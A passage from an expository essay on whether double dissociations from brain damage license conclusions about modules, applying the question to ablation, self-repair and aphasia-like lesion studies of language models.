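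These experiments also led Bullinaria to qualify his earlier conclusion with Chater. When irregular items appeared about 30 times as often as regular ones, a little damage mostly destroyed performance on regular items, and a lot of damage mostly destroyed performance on irregular ones. How quickly this happened depended on whether he removed units or connections. By carefully choosing how much of each to remove, he obtained a true crossover in a network whose processing was fully distributed. The proof that a crossover excludes a single resource still holds, because removing units and removing connections do not reduce one common quantity in the same way. But neither kind of damage targeted a part of the network that specialised in regular or irregular items.

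Regularity and frequency tend to trade off in language. Irregular words usually die out or become regular unless people use them often, so those that remain, such as "went", are mostly common. Researchers who want to show that regular and irregular verbs depend on different components therefore have to compare verbs of similar frequency.

### Opposite deficits from chance and from training

Random damage can also produce a double dissociation if researchers examine enough cases. Davies describes a study by Kim Plunkett and Stephan Bandelow, who trained one network to form the plurals of 2,280 nouns and the past tenses of 946 verbs. They made 13,720 damaged copies, each missing a different random 1 per cent of the connections. In 126 copies, performance on regular verbs stayed at 95 per cent or more of its original level while performance on irregular verbs fell to half or less. One copy showed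 the reverse. That copy could form a double dissociation with any of the 126, even though the network had a single route for all its verbs.

Juola and Plunkett had already argued in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* that cases like these are the two ends of a bell curve. Most random damage affects both kinds of item to a similar degree, but occasionally it affects one much more than the other. This matters in neuropsychology, where the patients who become famous are the ones with the clearest dissociations, and equally when someone ablates thousands of components in a language model and reports the two most striking results.

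Opposite deficits can arise even when only one of the two networks is damaged. McClelland and Lupyan, in *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, trained a network to produce regular and irregular past tenses. The intact network got all of them right. When they removed 80 per cent of its connections before training, it learned to produce 75 per cent of the regular forms but only 22 per cent of the irregular ones. In another version, they kept every connection but hid the regular ending in 60 per cent of the examples, as if a child often failed to hear the "d" at the end of "loved". This network scored 38 per cent on regular verbs and 97 per cent on irregular ones.

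The scores form a clear crossover, but one deficit came from missing connections and the other from information missing from training. McClelland and Lupyan don't offer the simulation as a realistic account of any child's language disorder. It does show that two systems that learned under different conditions can have opposite strengths without containing separate components for the two tasks. The same would apply to two language models trained on different text.

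### Lesions to a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested the methods of neuroscience on a device that engineers already understand completely, the MOS 6502 processor used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. They removed one transistor at a time from an exact simulation of the chip, which has 3,510 transistors, and recorded whether it could still start each game.

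Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the remaining transistors were necessary for only one game. If removing one transistor stops only Donkey Kong and removing another stops only Space Invaders, the two results form a double dissociation. The conditions are unusually good because the damage is precise, the chips were identical beforehand, and no part of them can recover or adapt.

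Here too, the modest conclusion is true, since each game depends on a part that the other does not need. It would be natural, but wrong, to name those parts after the games and conclude that the chip has a Donkey Kong module and a Space Invaders module. Jonas and Kording call this kind of conclusion grossly misleading. The transistors help to carry out simple operations, such as adding two numbers, and a particular game happens to need a particular operation when it starts.

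The comparison has limits, because neuropsychologists try to design tests that isolate one ability, whereas starting a video game involves many operations. Jonas and Kording say that their lesions might have been more informative if they had made the chip repeat a single mathematical operation, but they think neuroscientists rarely find a behaviour that needs only one aspect of the brain either. They also allow that removing larger pieces, such as the whole graphics chip, might roughly separate functions. Testing more behaviours would help to expose mistaken labels. For example, if a supposed Donkey Kong module actually adds numbers, removing it should also disrupt other programs that need the same addition.

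### Inference to the best explanation

Davies and Coltheart reply that these counterexamples do not undermine cognitive neuropsychology, because the argument from a double dissociation to separate modules is an inference to the best explanation, not a deduction. The simulations show that the premises can be true and the conclusion false, which would make a deduction invalid. An inference to the best explanation requires only that separate modules explain the evidence better than the available alternatives do. A doctor who diagnoses measles from a rash reasons in the same way, and the diagnosis is not a fallacy just because other illnesses also cause rashes.

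The history partly supports them. Teuber said in 1955 that "conclusive proof" required double dissociation, but Lawrence Weiskrantz pointed out in 1968 that the conclusion does not follow with logical certainty. Davies finds it hard to identify any neuropsychologist who clearly claimed otherwise. However, Shallice complained in 1988 that his colleagues had begun to treat explanations by isolable subsystems almost as if they followed logically.

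Davies uses Bayes' theorem to show how a double dissociation can count as evidence without being proof. Let T₂ be the theory that two tasks use separate routes, T₁ the theory that they share one, and DD the observed double dissociation. Then:

Pr(T₂ | DD) / Pr(T₁ | DD) = [Pr(DD | T₂) / Pr(DD | T₁)] × [Pr(T₂) / Pr(T₁)]

The last fraction compares how probable the theories were before the observation. The fraction before it, the likelihood ratio, compares how strongly each theory predicts a double dissociation. If the ratio is 25, the observation multiplies the odds of the two-route theory over the one-route theory by 25. The one-route theory may still be more probable if other evidence favoured it strongly enough.

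In a made-up example, Davies gives a one-route brain a 0.001 chance of producing a double dissociation in two patients. If the brain has two routes, he assumes they are equally likely to be spread throughout the cortex or to lie in different places. If they are spread out, the chance is again 0.001. If they lie in different places, the chance is 0.1 when the patients have damage in different places and zero when they have it in the same place. Without information about the sites of damage, the average for the two-route theory is 0.0255, so the likelihood ratio is 25.5 in favor of two routes. If scans show damage in different places, the ratio rises to 50.5.

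Teuber's condition that the injuries be at different sites, which later neuropsychologists dropped, can therefore strengthen the argument. But the extra support depends on both patients having their routes in the same places. If a swapped arrangement were equally likely, the ratio would fall back to 25.5. When researchers ablate two copies of one language model, the routes are in the same places because the copies start out identical.

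These probabilities are hard to obtain for a real case. Davies uses Plunkett and Bandelow's results to estimate Pr(DD | T₁) at about 1.3 in a million, the chance that two of their damaged networks, picked at random, would form a double dissociation. Such a low figure makes the evidence against a single route look stronger than it is, because neuropsychologists notice unusual patients rather than picking two at random. Anyone who searched all 13,720 networks would have found 126 suitable pairs. The relevant probability is the chance of finding at least one double dissociation in a search of that size, which can be high even for a single-route system.

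We also need to estimate the other half of the ratio. Davies suggests building a network with separate routes for regular and irregular verbs, damaging it at random in the same way, and counting its double dissociations. Plunkett and Bandelow propose comparing how often each single dissociation occurs. Their single-route network lost irregular verbs alone over a hundred times as often as regular verbs alone, while a two-route network might produce a more even split. Such counts would be better evidence than one remarkable pair of cases with opposite deficits.

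The long debate about reading aloud shows how the inference can work when researchers consider rival explanations. The patient KT read every regular word and every made-up word correctly but only 47 per cent of irregular words, such as "pint". The patient WB read 90 per cent of real words but no made-up ones. Coltheart and others explained this by proposing two routes for reading, one that looks up whole words and one that applies rules linking spelling to sound.

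In 1989 Mark Seidenberg and James McClelland questioned whether reading needs two routes. They trained a single network on 2,897 one-syllable words, and it pronounced more than 97 per cent of them correctly but did badly on made-up words. A later network by Plaut and colleagues read all its training words correctly and handled made-up words about as well as adults do. One mechanism could therefore read both irregular and made-up words. But to explain the patients' reading problems, these researchers also used a second route, which goes from spelling to sound through meaning. In their model, the direct route reads both kinds of word, while the route through meaning helps only with irregular ones, so neither route is just for made-up words.

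The double dissociation could not distinguish between these two models, so both sides turned to other evidence. Supporters of the network model pointed out that patients who have difficulty with irregular words have often also lost knowledge of what words mean. Coltheart and colleagues replied that some patients with such a loss still read irregular words normally. The network model's supporters suggested that people differ, before any damage, in how much they rely on each route. Coltheart called this circular, because nobody had measured how the patients read before they were ill.

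Davies and Coltheart's reply therefore successfully defends the argument as a form of reasoning, but a double dissociation is not enough on its own. Researchers must still describe the rival systems in enough detail to work out what damage would do to them. Despite his counterexamples, Chater accepts that deficits can be informative in this way. He thinks even a single dissociation can be strong evidence if whole classes of model cannot reproduce it, and cites WB's inability to read made-up words as a problem for some network models.

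### A recent defence and a recent critique

Ilie and Jaeggi defend the view that dissociations reveal a modular mind. One of their examples contrasts seeing objects with acting on them. The patient RV could see objects but could not grasp them accurately, while the patient DF could grasp objects that she could not identify by sight. Ilie and Jaeggi reject most of Fodor's criteria and treat specialisation as a matter of degree. They also accept that damage to one module usually impairs its neighbours. For example, a small injury to the part of the brain that recognises faces may impair only face recognition, but a larger one often impairs the recognition of other objects too.

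Their looser definition makes the claim much easier to defend, but it also counts Plaut's direct and clean-up pathways as modules. Ilie and Jaeggi want to establish the more specific claim that natural selection shaped each module to solve a problem our ancestors faced. A double dissociation cannot support that part of their theory, because the pathways in Plaut and Shallice's network also dissociate, and they acquired their different roles by learning 40 words.

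Guiral (2026), in *Systemic neuropsychology*, denies that psychological functions correspond to discrete modules. On this view, which builds on the work of the Soviet neuropsychologist Alexander Luria, a function is a changing organisation of many brain areas that work towards a result. The result stays constant, but the parts that produce it may vary. For instance, people can make the same movement with different combinations of muscles, and after an injury the brain may recover a function by combining its remaining areas in a new way.

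Guiral's argument is theoretical, and we still need to explain why some injuries impair one ability and spare another. It mainly challenges inferences from what a patient can still do to how healthy people do it. If the brain has reorganised itself, a preserved ability may no longer depend on the parts that normally support it, just as the fruit-picker's success with the left hand is little evidence of how people usually pick fruit. The objection is strongest for patients tested long after the injury, such as KF, and weakest for tests made before the brain could reorganise.

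## Ablation as artificial brain damage

Ablation is precise and reversible, and it gives a language model no time to reorganise, because the weights stay the same throughout the test. The intact model also provides a full record of what the system could do before the damage, which neuropsychologists rarely have of their patients. Magnetic stimulation through the skull lets researchers intervene directly in people's brains, but *Are Formal and Functional Linguistic Mechanisms Dissociated in Language Models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2026) points out that it is less precise than ablation.

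Ablation has problems of its own, though, because something has to replace the disabled part's output, and that replacement affects the rest of the model.

### Zero ablation, mean ablation and activation patching

A language model keeps a running total for each token, called the residual stream. Every attention head and layer of neurons reads this total, computes something from it and adds the result. The final total determines how probable each possible next token is. Most ablations replace the numbers that one of these components adds.

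Suppose one number in a head's output is 6 when the subject of a sentence is plural and 4 when it is singular, and the model is reading "The keys to the cabinet". A researcher can disable the head in three common ways:

- In zero ablation, the researcher runs the model as far as the head, replaces the 6 with 0, and lets the later layers continue from there.
- In mean ablation, the researcher first runs the intact model on many other texts and averages the head's output. If half the subjects are plural, the average is 5, and this replaces the 6. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) used 20,000 texts and took a separate average for each position in the text.
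- In activation patching, the researcher first runs the model on a chosen second text, such as "The key to the cabinet", and records the 4. The 4 then replaces the 6 while the model reads the original text. If the model now prefers "is" to "are", the head was carrying information about whether the subject is plural. The two texts are a minimal pair, meaning that they differ in one relevant respect and so call for different answers. When researchers pick the second text at random, they call the method resample ablation.

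Zeroing removes everything the head adds, while the other two methods remove only what varies from text to text. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) counts this as an advantage, because it lets researchers study one narrow task without destroying general abilities such as grammar. But a head that did the same essential job on every text would look unimportant under mean ablation, because its average output would have the same effect.

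### Why a failure need not show what the part did

In the example, the later layers have only ever received numbers between 4 and 6, so a zero is unlike anything they met in training. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, give a way to measure how far such a replacement goes. They place every possible replacement *v* on a scale:

λ = 2(*m* − *v*) / Δ

Here *m* is the midpoint between the head's outputs on the two texts of a minimal pair, and Δ is the output on the second text minus the output on the first. With the plural sentence first, *m* is 5 and Δ is −2. The normal value 6 then gives λ = 1, the neutral value 5 gives λ = 0, and the singular value 4 gives λ = −1. Setting the output to zero gives λ = −5. A researcher who does this to delete the information about number instead sends a signal five times as strongly "singular" as any real singular sentence would.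 Because *m* and Δ differ between pairs of texts, zero ablation gives a different λ for each pair.

Zeroing a component can lower the score even on tasks for which that component does nothing. All components share the residual stream, so, as *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains, the change can disturb later components that the task does need. A drop in the score could therefore mean either that the task uses the zeroed component or that zeroing it disturbed others. Replacing the component's output with its average is safer, but the average may also be a value that never occurs, as when a number is always either 3 or −3. Hanna and colleagues prefer activation patching for this reason, since it inserts only values the component has produced.

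Abnormal totals can even improve a score. Before predicting the next token, a model rescales the final total to a standard size. If the disabled head's output pointed in the same direction as the other components' outputs, the total is smaller without it, and the rescaling magnifies what is left. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found a head in the small model Pythia-160M that has only this rescaling after it. Zeroing the head sometimes raised the correct token's score, even though the head had contributed to that score. This is one way ablation can violate monotonicity, the assumption that losing more of a resource never helps.

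Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, tested whether the damage from ablating part of an image classifier reflects what that part computes. They replaced a block's output with its average and compared the effect with that of a second disturbance of exactly the same size at the same place, but with its numbers shuffled to make it unrelated to the block's computation. In the smallest version of MambaVision, the real and shuffled disturbances lowered accuracy on 50,000 images by almost the same amount, with an average difference of less than 0.05 percentage points. The ablations had mostly measured how fragile the model was at each place. In another model, DeiT-Small, some real ablations lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than their shuffled versions, so the test can detect a block's contribution when there is one. There was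 little to detect in MambaVision, because removing a single block lowered accuracy by only about a third of a point on average.

### Self-repair

Disabling an important part can also cause little damage. The language model GPT-2 Small has three attention heads that help it complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The model gives each possible next word a logit, a raw score that it converts into a probability. According to *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), the logit for "Mary" is normally 2.57 higher than the logit for "John", and disabling all three heads reduces this lead by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensate. To find such backups, the method disables each remaining head twice, once with the main heads working and once with them disabled. Disabling a backup has a much larger effect in the second case.

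In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured this compensation in a model with 7 billion weights. They gave the model 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport a certain athlete plays, and disabled one layer at a time. When they disabled an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. Some late layers of neurons, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, lowered it less. In the middle of the model, the two reactions together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logits. The model compensated even though it had not been trained with parts randomly switched off, which an earlier theory had proposed as the reason models learn to compensate.

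Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several families of models reading ordinary text. They compared how much a head adds directly to the correct token's logit with how much that logit falls when the head is disabled. If a head adds 0.5 and disabling it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3. The amount of self-repair varied greatly from one token to the next and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution. Perhaps 30 per cent of it came from the rescaling described above. They concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

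Ahmad and colleagues tested whether backups switch on when a part fails or are already active. Four models, each with 7 to 9 billion weights, judged whether statements were true or false, and in each model one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the verdict. The researchers turned the signal from these neurons down in steps, from normal through neutral to fully reversed. If a later unit switched on in response to damage, its response would stay flat at first and then rise. But in 68 of the 81 later units examined, the response changed roughly linearly with the signal. Of these 68 units, 52 opposed the main neurons' signal, and did so more strongly when the signal was stronger. They were therefore already active before the damage, and weakening the signal reduced their opposition.

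The straight line held for one task with a one-word answer, and the 81 units were chosen because they promote or suppress words related to truth. Other evidence only partly fits the brake account. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten information-retrieving heads from the model Pythia-410M, one after another. Other heads normally suppress copying, but by the tenth removal they had almost stopped doing so, as the account predicts. But the backup heads did not respond in the same way when the researchers cut only their direct input from the retrieval heads, so the response must also depend on indirect routes.

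Whether self-repair breaks subtractivity depends on how strictly we define subtractivity. In Davies's version, damage must not add new components, and ablation adds none. But researchers usually want to treat the damaged system as the normal one minus the missing part's contribution, and self-repair makes this false. Suppose a head contributes equally to tasks I and II, but only task I has backups. Disabling it would impair task II and spare task I, and we would wrongly conclude that task I does not normally use the head. The mistake is similar to the one in Chater's example of the injured fruit-picker who uses the other hand.

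Disabling components in groups can reveal effects that don't show up when each is disabled alone. When Kousar and Zia removed all the blocks of one type from their image models, the damage was 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the losses from removing each block alone.

### Retraining after damage

A brain also relearns over the months after an injury. Psychologists have simulated this in a copy of Plaut and colleagues' reading network, which turns spelling into sound by a single route, without using meaning. They trained ten versions of the network on 2,998 words, damaged the networks, and retrained them on the same words.

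Immediately after the damage, the network read rare irregular words only somewhat worse than other words. Retraining greatly widened the gap. With 60 per cent of its middle units removed, the network at first read fewer than 10 per cent of words of any kind correctly. About 100 rounds of retraining brought it to at least 85 per cent on most kinds of word, but to only 45 per cent on rare irregular ones. After retraining, the network's errors also more often came from reading an irregular word as if it were regular, such as "pint" to rhyme with "mint". The share of such errors rose from under 10 per cent to over 80 per cent in some simulations.

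Slow damage made the dissociation even stronger. To imitate a progressive brain disease, the psychologists removed 1 per cent of the connections from the letters at a time and retrained the network briefly after each loss. With 70 per cent of the connections gone, the network read 96 per cent of common irregular words and 25 per cent of rare ones. When they removed the same share all at once and then retrained the network, it read 100 per cent of the common words and 45 per cent of the rare ones.

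This resembles the reading of the patient KT, who had a progressive disease. The simulation shows that a strong dissociation can result as much from relearning as from the organisation of the healthy system. It does not show that KT had only one reading route, and the psychologists think that most such patients have trouble because they have lost the meanings of words. Researchers who ablate a language model avoid the problem of relearning as long as they do not train the damaged model further before testing it.

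### Whether different models share one architecture

Universality holds automatically for two copies of one model, but it becomes uncertain when researchers generalise to language models as a whole.

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer added, even when nothing is damaged. On a similarity score from −1 for opposite contributions to 1 for identical ones, neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2. Disabling a layer in Llama therefore also changes the next layer's correction. The GPT-2 and Phi families do not show the pattern, so results from GPT-2, on which much of the early work on self-repair relied, may not carry over to models that do. The pattern develops during training. In OLMo 7B it was absent after 5 per cent of training and visible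 after 21 per cent.

There is much less evidence about repeated training runs of the same model. Kousar and Zia could not check whether their results would vary between runs, because the developers had released only one trained model of each size. Such a check requires training the model several times. The psychologists did this with the small reading network, training it ten times from different random starting weights and averaging the results.

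### Controls

Disabling almost any large set of components lowers scores, so researchers need to compare their ablation with random ones of the same size. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, did this for six tasks, including addition, logic and school science questions, in five models. For each task they identified a circuit, the small set of components that seemed to matter most, and compared the effect of disabling it with that of disabling a random set with the same number of attention heads and layers of neurons. They measure necessity as how much lower the score is without the circuit than after the random ablation, as a share of the intact score. If a model normally scores 90 per cent, 75 after the random ablation and 30 without the circuit, the necessity is (75 − 30) / 90, or 0.5.

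Ablations of equal size can differ in how much they harm the model overall, so a claim of selective damage also needs a comparison between ablations that do similar overall harm. Researchers should choose which components to ablate using one set of questions and measure the damage on another, because some components will seem selective by luck. Li and Subramani used 1,000 examples of each task to find its circuit and 200 different ones to measure the damage.

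Researchers test whether a circuit is necessary for an ability by disabling it and seeing whether the ability fails. They test whether it is sufficient by disabling everything else and seeing whether the ability survives. The three heads in GPT-2 Small contribute heavily to choosing the right name in the intact model, but they seem barely necessary because backup heads take over when they are disabled. A part that every computation relies on, by contrast, is necessary for the task but could never perform it alone.

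Such general-purpose parts are common, and a random ablation does not reveal them. Most of Li and Subramani's circuits passed the test of necessity. But when the circuits consisted of whole heads and layers of neurons, disabling a task's own circuit lowered the task's score by only 0.7 points more than disabling other tasks' circuits did. A second method of finding circuits gave a gap of 5.4 points. These components mattered for nearly all the tasks. Circuits made up of individual neurons were much more specific, with gaps of 29.4 and 26.8 points. However, different examples of the same task relied on mostly different neurons, so these circuits were a poor description of the whole task. Researchers who make a claim about one ability therefore need to test other abilities too, and the results may depend on the size of the parts they disable.

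### Aphasia-like symptoms in language models

Several groups have compared damaged language models with people who have aphasia. Most of this work involves Broca's aphasia, in which people speak haltingly and with broken grammar, and Wernicke's aphasia, in which they speak fluently but make little sense.

Wang and Li (2025), in *Finding Modularity in Large Language Models*, had a Chinese model describe a drawing used to test for aphasia. They damaged the model in many places and compared its descriptions with those of 51 patients, using automatic measures of text similarity. Disabling a single layer or attention head made the output most similar to Wernicke's aphasia, but the margins were small. On one measure, the average similarity was 0.63 for Wernicke's, 0.60 for Broca's and 0.57 for global aphasia, which affects all aspects of language. They also disabled the most influential 1 per cent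 of weights in each of 224 parts of the model. The results resembled Broca's aphasia for 16 parts, Wernicke's for five and global aphasia for three. A damaged model will always resemble one patient group more than the others, even if it resembles none closely. Some of the output they matched to global aphasia consisted of random symbols.

*Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) reports a much closer match. A program trained to recognise types of aphasia assigned 80 to 95 per cent of the models' outputs to the intended type. But the researchers had first fitted the models to the speech of real patients, so much of the resemblance may be imitation.

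*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2026) instead examines which symptoms appear when the damage isn't chosen to produce a particular type of aphasia. The researchers used five models with about 1 billion weights each, from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families. Each layer has seven main tables of weights, four for attention and three for its neurons. The researchers damaged one table in one layer at a time, setting none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of its weights to zero. The models produced 112,426 outputs when prompted to describe scenes, show understanding of words and sentences, or repeat text. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked each output for 21 symptoms. It also checked 6,000 human texts, 1,000 from each of five types of aphasia and 1,000 from people without aphasia.

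All the symptoms appeared in the models, but in very different proportions:

| Symptom | Human texts | Model outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Difficulty finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Straying off topic | 31.6% | 39.4% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |

Many of the ablations did almost nothing, which lowers all the models' averages. This cannot explain why the models got stuck in loops four times as often as people. In a smaller set of texts marked by speech and language specialists, 33 pairs of symptoms tended to occur together in people, but only three did in models. Fifty of the 306 human texts fitted a classical type of aphasia, and none of the 255 model texts did.

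Roll and colleagues did find some organisation in the models. Damage to the neurons led more often to vague, formulaic or off-topic text, while damage to attention led more often to problems with fluency and the sounds of words. The difference was small but had the same direction in all three model families, which is some evidence that other models share it. It remained when the researchers replaced weights with their average instead of zero. Grammatical symptoms were most common after damage to the earliest layers, and damage in the last 30 per cent of a model had almost no effect. A model with 7 billion weights showed no detectable symptoms until the researchers damaged more than one layer.

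The October 2026 paper *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* seems to contradict these results. It used a program that sorts text into normal speech, three groups of aphasia and "model scrambles", which are failures that no patient would produce. A search first disabled each attention head alone and ranked the heads by how aphasic the model's story then sounded. It then disabled heads together, adding them in that order until the program gave the target type a probability above 50 per cent, and finally restored every head it could without losing the effect. The search succeeded in 38 of 42 combinations of model, storytelling task and target type, compared with two for an earlier method by Wang and colleagues that relies on text similarity. Human experts agreed with 90 per cent of the program's labels, so the search was not merely exploiting the program's mistakes.

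The October paper shows that disabling the right combination of heads can make a model sound like a person with aphasia, while Roll and colleagues show that most damage does not have this effect. The site of a stroke isn't selected for its effect on speech, so typical damage is the better test of whether models and brains share an organisation. Searching many combinations of heads can turn up a human-like result even if such results are rare, just as searching thousands of damaged networks can turn up a double dissociation.

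The studies also generated text differently. Roll and colleagues' models always chose the most probable next token, with no penalty for repetition. The October paper found that some undamaged models loop when they generate text this way, and added a penalty to prevent it. Some of the loops in the table above may therefore come from the generation method, as Roll and colleagues acknowledge. Their contrast between attention and neurons held when the method changed, but how symptoms combined depended on the method.

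### Reasoning from a component the model lacks

Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues applied the argument from a missing processing stage to picture naming in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients* (November 2026). Many psychologists think that people name a picture in two stages, first choosing a word and then assembling its sounds. The model LLaVA 1.6 names pictures in written tokens and has no stage for assembling sounds. If the two stages are separate in people, the pictures that are difficult for a damaged LLaVA should match those on which patients make errors in choosing a word, but not those on which they make errors in assembling its sounds.

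The researchers added random noise to LLaVA's weights and collected about 37 million of its attempts to name 175 pictures. They compared these with 88 patients' responses to the same pictures. For each of eight kinds of response, they calculated whether the pictures that most often produced it in patients also did so in the model. Six kinds matched moderately well, with correlations from 0.32 to 0.50, including correct answers and errors of meaning, such as "dog" for "cat". Words that merely sound similar, such as "mat" for "cat", and invented words unrelated to the target did not match, with correlations of 0.11 and 0.08.

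The result fits the prediction, but the prediction was less risky than it appears. Yang and colleagues had made clear forecasts for only six of the eight kinds of response. They left open the other two, failing to respond and inventing a word that sounds like the target. Their earlier work had also shown that damaged models seldom substitute similar-sounding words. A missing correlation can have many causes besides the absence of a sound stage. A stronger test would repeat the experiment with a model that does assemble speech sounds, in which the two unmatched kinds of error should begin to match.

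## Whether language and reasoning separate inside language models

Language models seldom show the symptoms of human aphasia when damaged, but they might still resemble the brain by keeping language separate from reasoning. *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024) drew the distinction that later studies use, between formal and functional linguistic competence. Formal competence means getting the form of language right, which includes knowing that "blick" could be an English word but "bnick" could not, and that "the dogs in my bedroom" takes "are". Functional competence means using language to reason and act, which also requires abilities that are not specific to language, such as mathematics, knowledge of the world, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people. The sentence "Fourteen is a prime number" is grammatical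 but shows a failure of functional competence.

In 2024 Mahowald and colleagues judged that models had nearly mastered the form of English but reasoned unreliably, citing GPT-3's trouble with adding three-digit numbers. That assessment is now out of date. Two years later, the six models that Han and colleagues tested averaged between 81 and 85 per cent in language and in three kinds of reasoning, and did as well at formal reasoning as at language. Still open is Mahowald and colleagues' conjecture that a model that masters both kinds of competence may need separate mechanisms for them, or at least benefit from having them. Engineers could build the separation in, or it could emerge during training.

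### The evidence from people

The conjecture comes from brain research. Scans show that a set of areas, usually in the left frontal and temporal lobes, becomes active when people hear, read or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, follow logical arguments, read computer code or listen to music. Some people with global aphasia, who have lost almost all language, can still play chess, solve arithmetic problems and reason about cause and effect. People with semantic dementia, a degenerative disease, can still speak but have trouble with facts such as the usual colour of a pumpkin, even when the test uses pictures. Together, the two groups form a double dissociation between language and knowledge of the world.

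Researchers disagree about how much language the patients with spared reasoning had lost. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* describes two people with global aphasia, S.A. and P.R., whose strokes had destroyed much of the language network. Neither could name any pictures aloud, but both matched words to pictures well. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* argues that such patients have mainly lost grammar and may still have inner speech. Its patients with severe aphasia could not match words to pictures, and they reasoned poorly.

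Poor reasoning in people with severe aphasia is an association between two deficits, so it may only mean that a large stroke damaged two neighbouring systems. *Different Cognitive Profiles of Patients with Severe Aphasia* reviews an earlier study of 17 people with global aphasia, whose other abilities ranged from almost intact to severely impaired. The almost intact cases are more informative because they show that an adult can reason with very little language, though not that anyone could reason with none.

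They also don't show that a person could have learned to reason without language. *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (2025) accepts that language and reasoning dissociate, but argues that language helps people and models form useful abstractions. Ablation has the same limit because it tests a model after training.

### Separate regions for sentences and equations

The nearest equivalent to a brain scan for a language model is a record of its activations as it processes text. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2025) recorded the activations of three models with 7 to 9 billion weights in *On Representational Dissociation of Language and Arithmetic in Large Language Models*. Their language inputs were 500 texts in five languages and 200 questions with numerical answers, such as "What is the atomic number of hydrogen?" Their arithmetic inputs were 100 equations in digits and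 200 spelled out in words. They then trained an activation probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input, to distinguish language inputs from arithmetic inputs.

In Gemma 2 9B, the probe made no mistakes on new inputs in any layer after the initial step that turns tokens into numbers. Digits alone cannot explain this, because the spelled-out equations contain none. But perfect separation was easy to get, since the same kind of probe also distinguished equations in digits from equations in words without error. The original probe also classed every school word problem that Kisako and colleagues gave it as language, in every layer, even though these problems require arithmetic. The "arithmetic region" therefore contains bare equations, not everything that needs arithmetic. Kisako and colleagues acknowledge that a claim about abilities would need an intervention that harms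 only fluency or only reasoning.

### Ablating language-selective units

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) tried such an intervention in *The LLM Language Network*. Neuroscientists locate a person's language network by comparing brain activity while the person reads sentences with activity while they read lists of made-up words, which lack grammar and meaning. AlKhamissi and colleagues gave ten models 240 sentences and 240 such lists, each 12 words long. They measured every number in the residual stream after each layer (131,072 units in an 8-billion-weight Llama model) and picked the 1 per cent that responded most selectively to sentences.

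Ablating these units severely impaired the models' language. After the ablation, Mistral 7B continued "The quick brown fox" by repeating the word "fool". When the same number of random units were ablated instead, it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog". Ablating only the top 0.125 per cent of units lowered scores on tests of grammar and comprehension by 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for random units.

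The results for reasoning were mixed. The researchers looked for units involved in demanding thought by comparing hard with easy arithmetic, and for units involved in social inference by comparing ten stories about people with false beliefs with ten about outdated photographs or maps. Ablating the demanding-thought units impaired mathematics more than random ablation did in three of ten models, and ablating the social units had a specific effect in four of ten. None of the models had more than 13 billion weights, so larger ones might give a clearer answer.

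Hanna and colleagues question even the result for language. A few units in a language model have values up to 20 times as large as others in their layer, and rounding these values can ruin the model. Comparing activity between sentences and non-words is likely to pick out such units, whatever they do, and a random sample will mostly miss them. The random control therefore does not rule out the possibility that disabling the selected units impairs language by damaging the model as a whole.

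The experiment also did not show that reasoning survives the loss of language. AlKhamissi and colleagues note that a model without its language units cannot understand the question, so it fails any task posed in words. Psychologists can test a person with aphasia without using words, for example with a chessboard, but they can give a text-only model a problem only as text.

### How attribution patching finds a circuit

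Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits instead of selecting units by how active they are. A circuit is a small part of a model that is enough to reproduce its behaviour on a task. They treated each model as a network of attention heads and layers of neurons, joined by edges that carry one component's output to a later one.

The search starts from minimal pairs, such as "The keys on the table" and "The key on the table", which call for "are" and "is". Activation patching would show how much each component matters, but only one at a time, and a large model has over a million neurons. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once:

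attribution = (*z*₁ − *z*₂) × *g*

Here *z*₁ is a component's activation on the original input and *z*₂ is its activation on the alternative. The gradient *g* is how fast the model's preference for the correct answer changes with that activation. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 for "keys" and 1 for "key", and raising it by 1 would increase the preference for "are" by 0.2. Its attribution is (3 − 1) × 0.2, or 0.4. A neuron scores zero if it has no influence on the verb or is equally active on both sentences.

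The formula assumes that the preference changes in a straight line, which is often wrong. Hanna and colleagues therefore averaged the gradient over several points between the two inputs. They then built up a circuit from the highest-scoring edges until its faithfulness reached at least 85 per cent. Faithfulness is:

*F* = (*m*_C − *m*₀) / (*m* − *m*₀)

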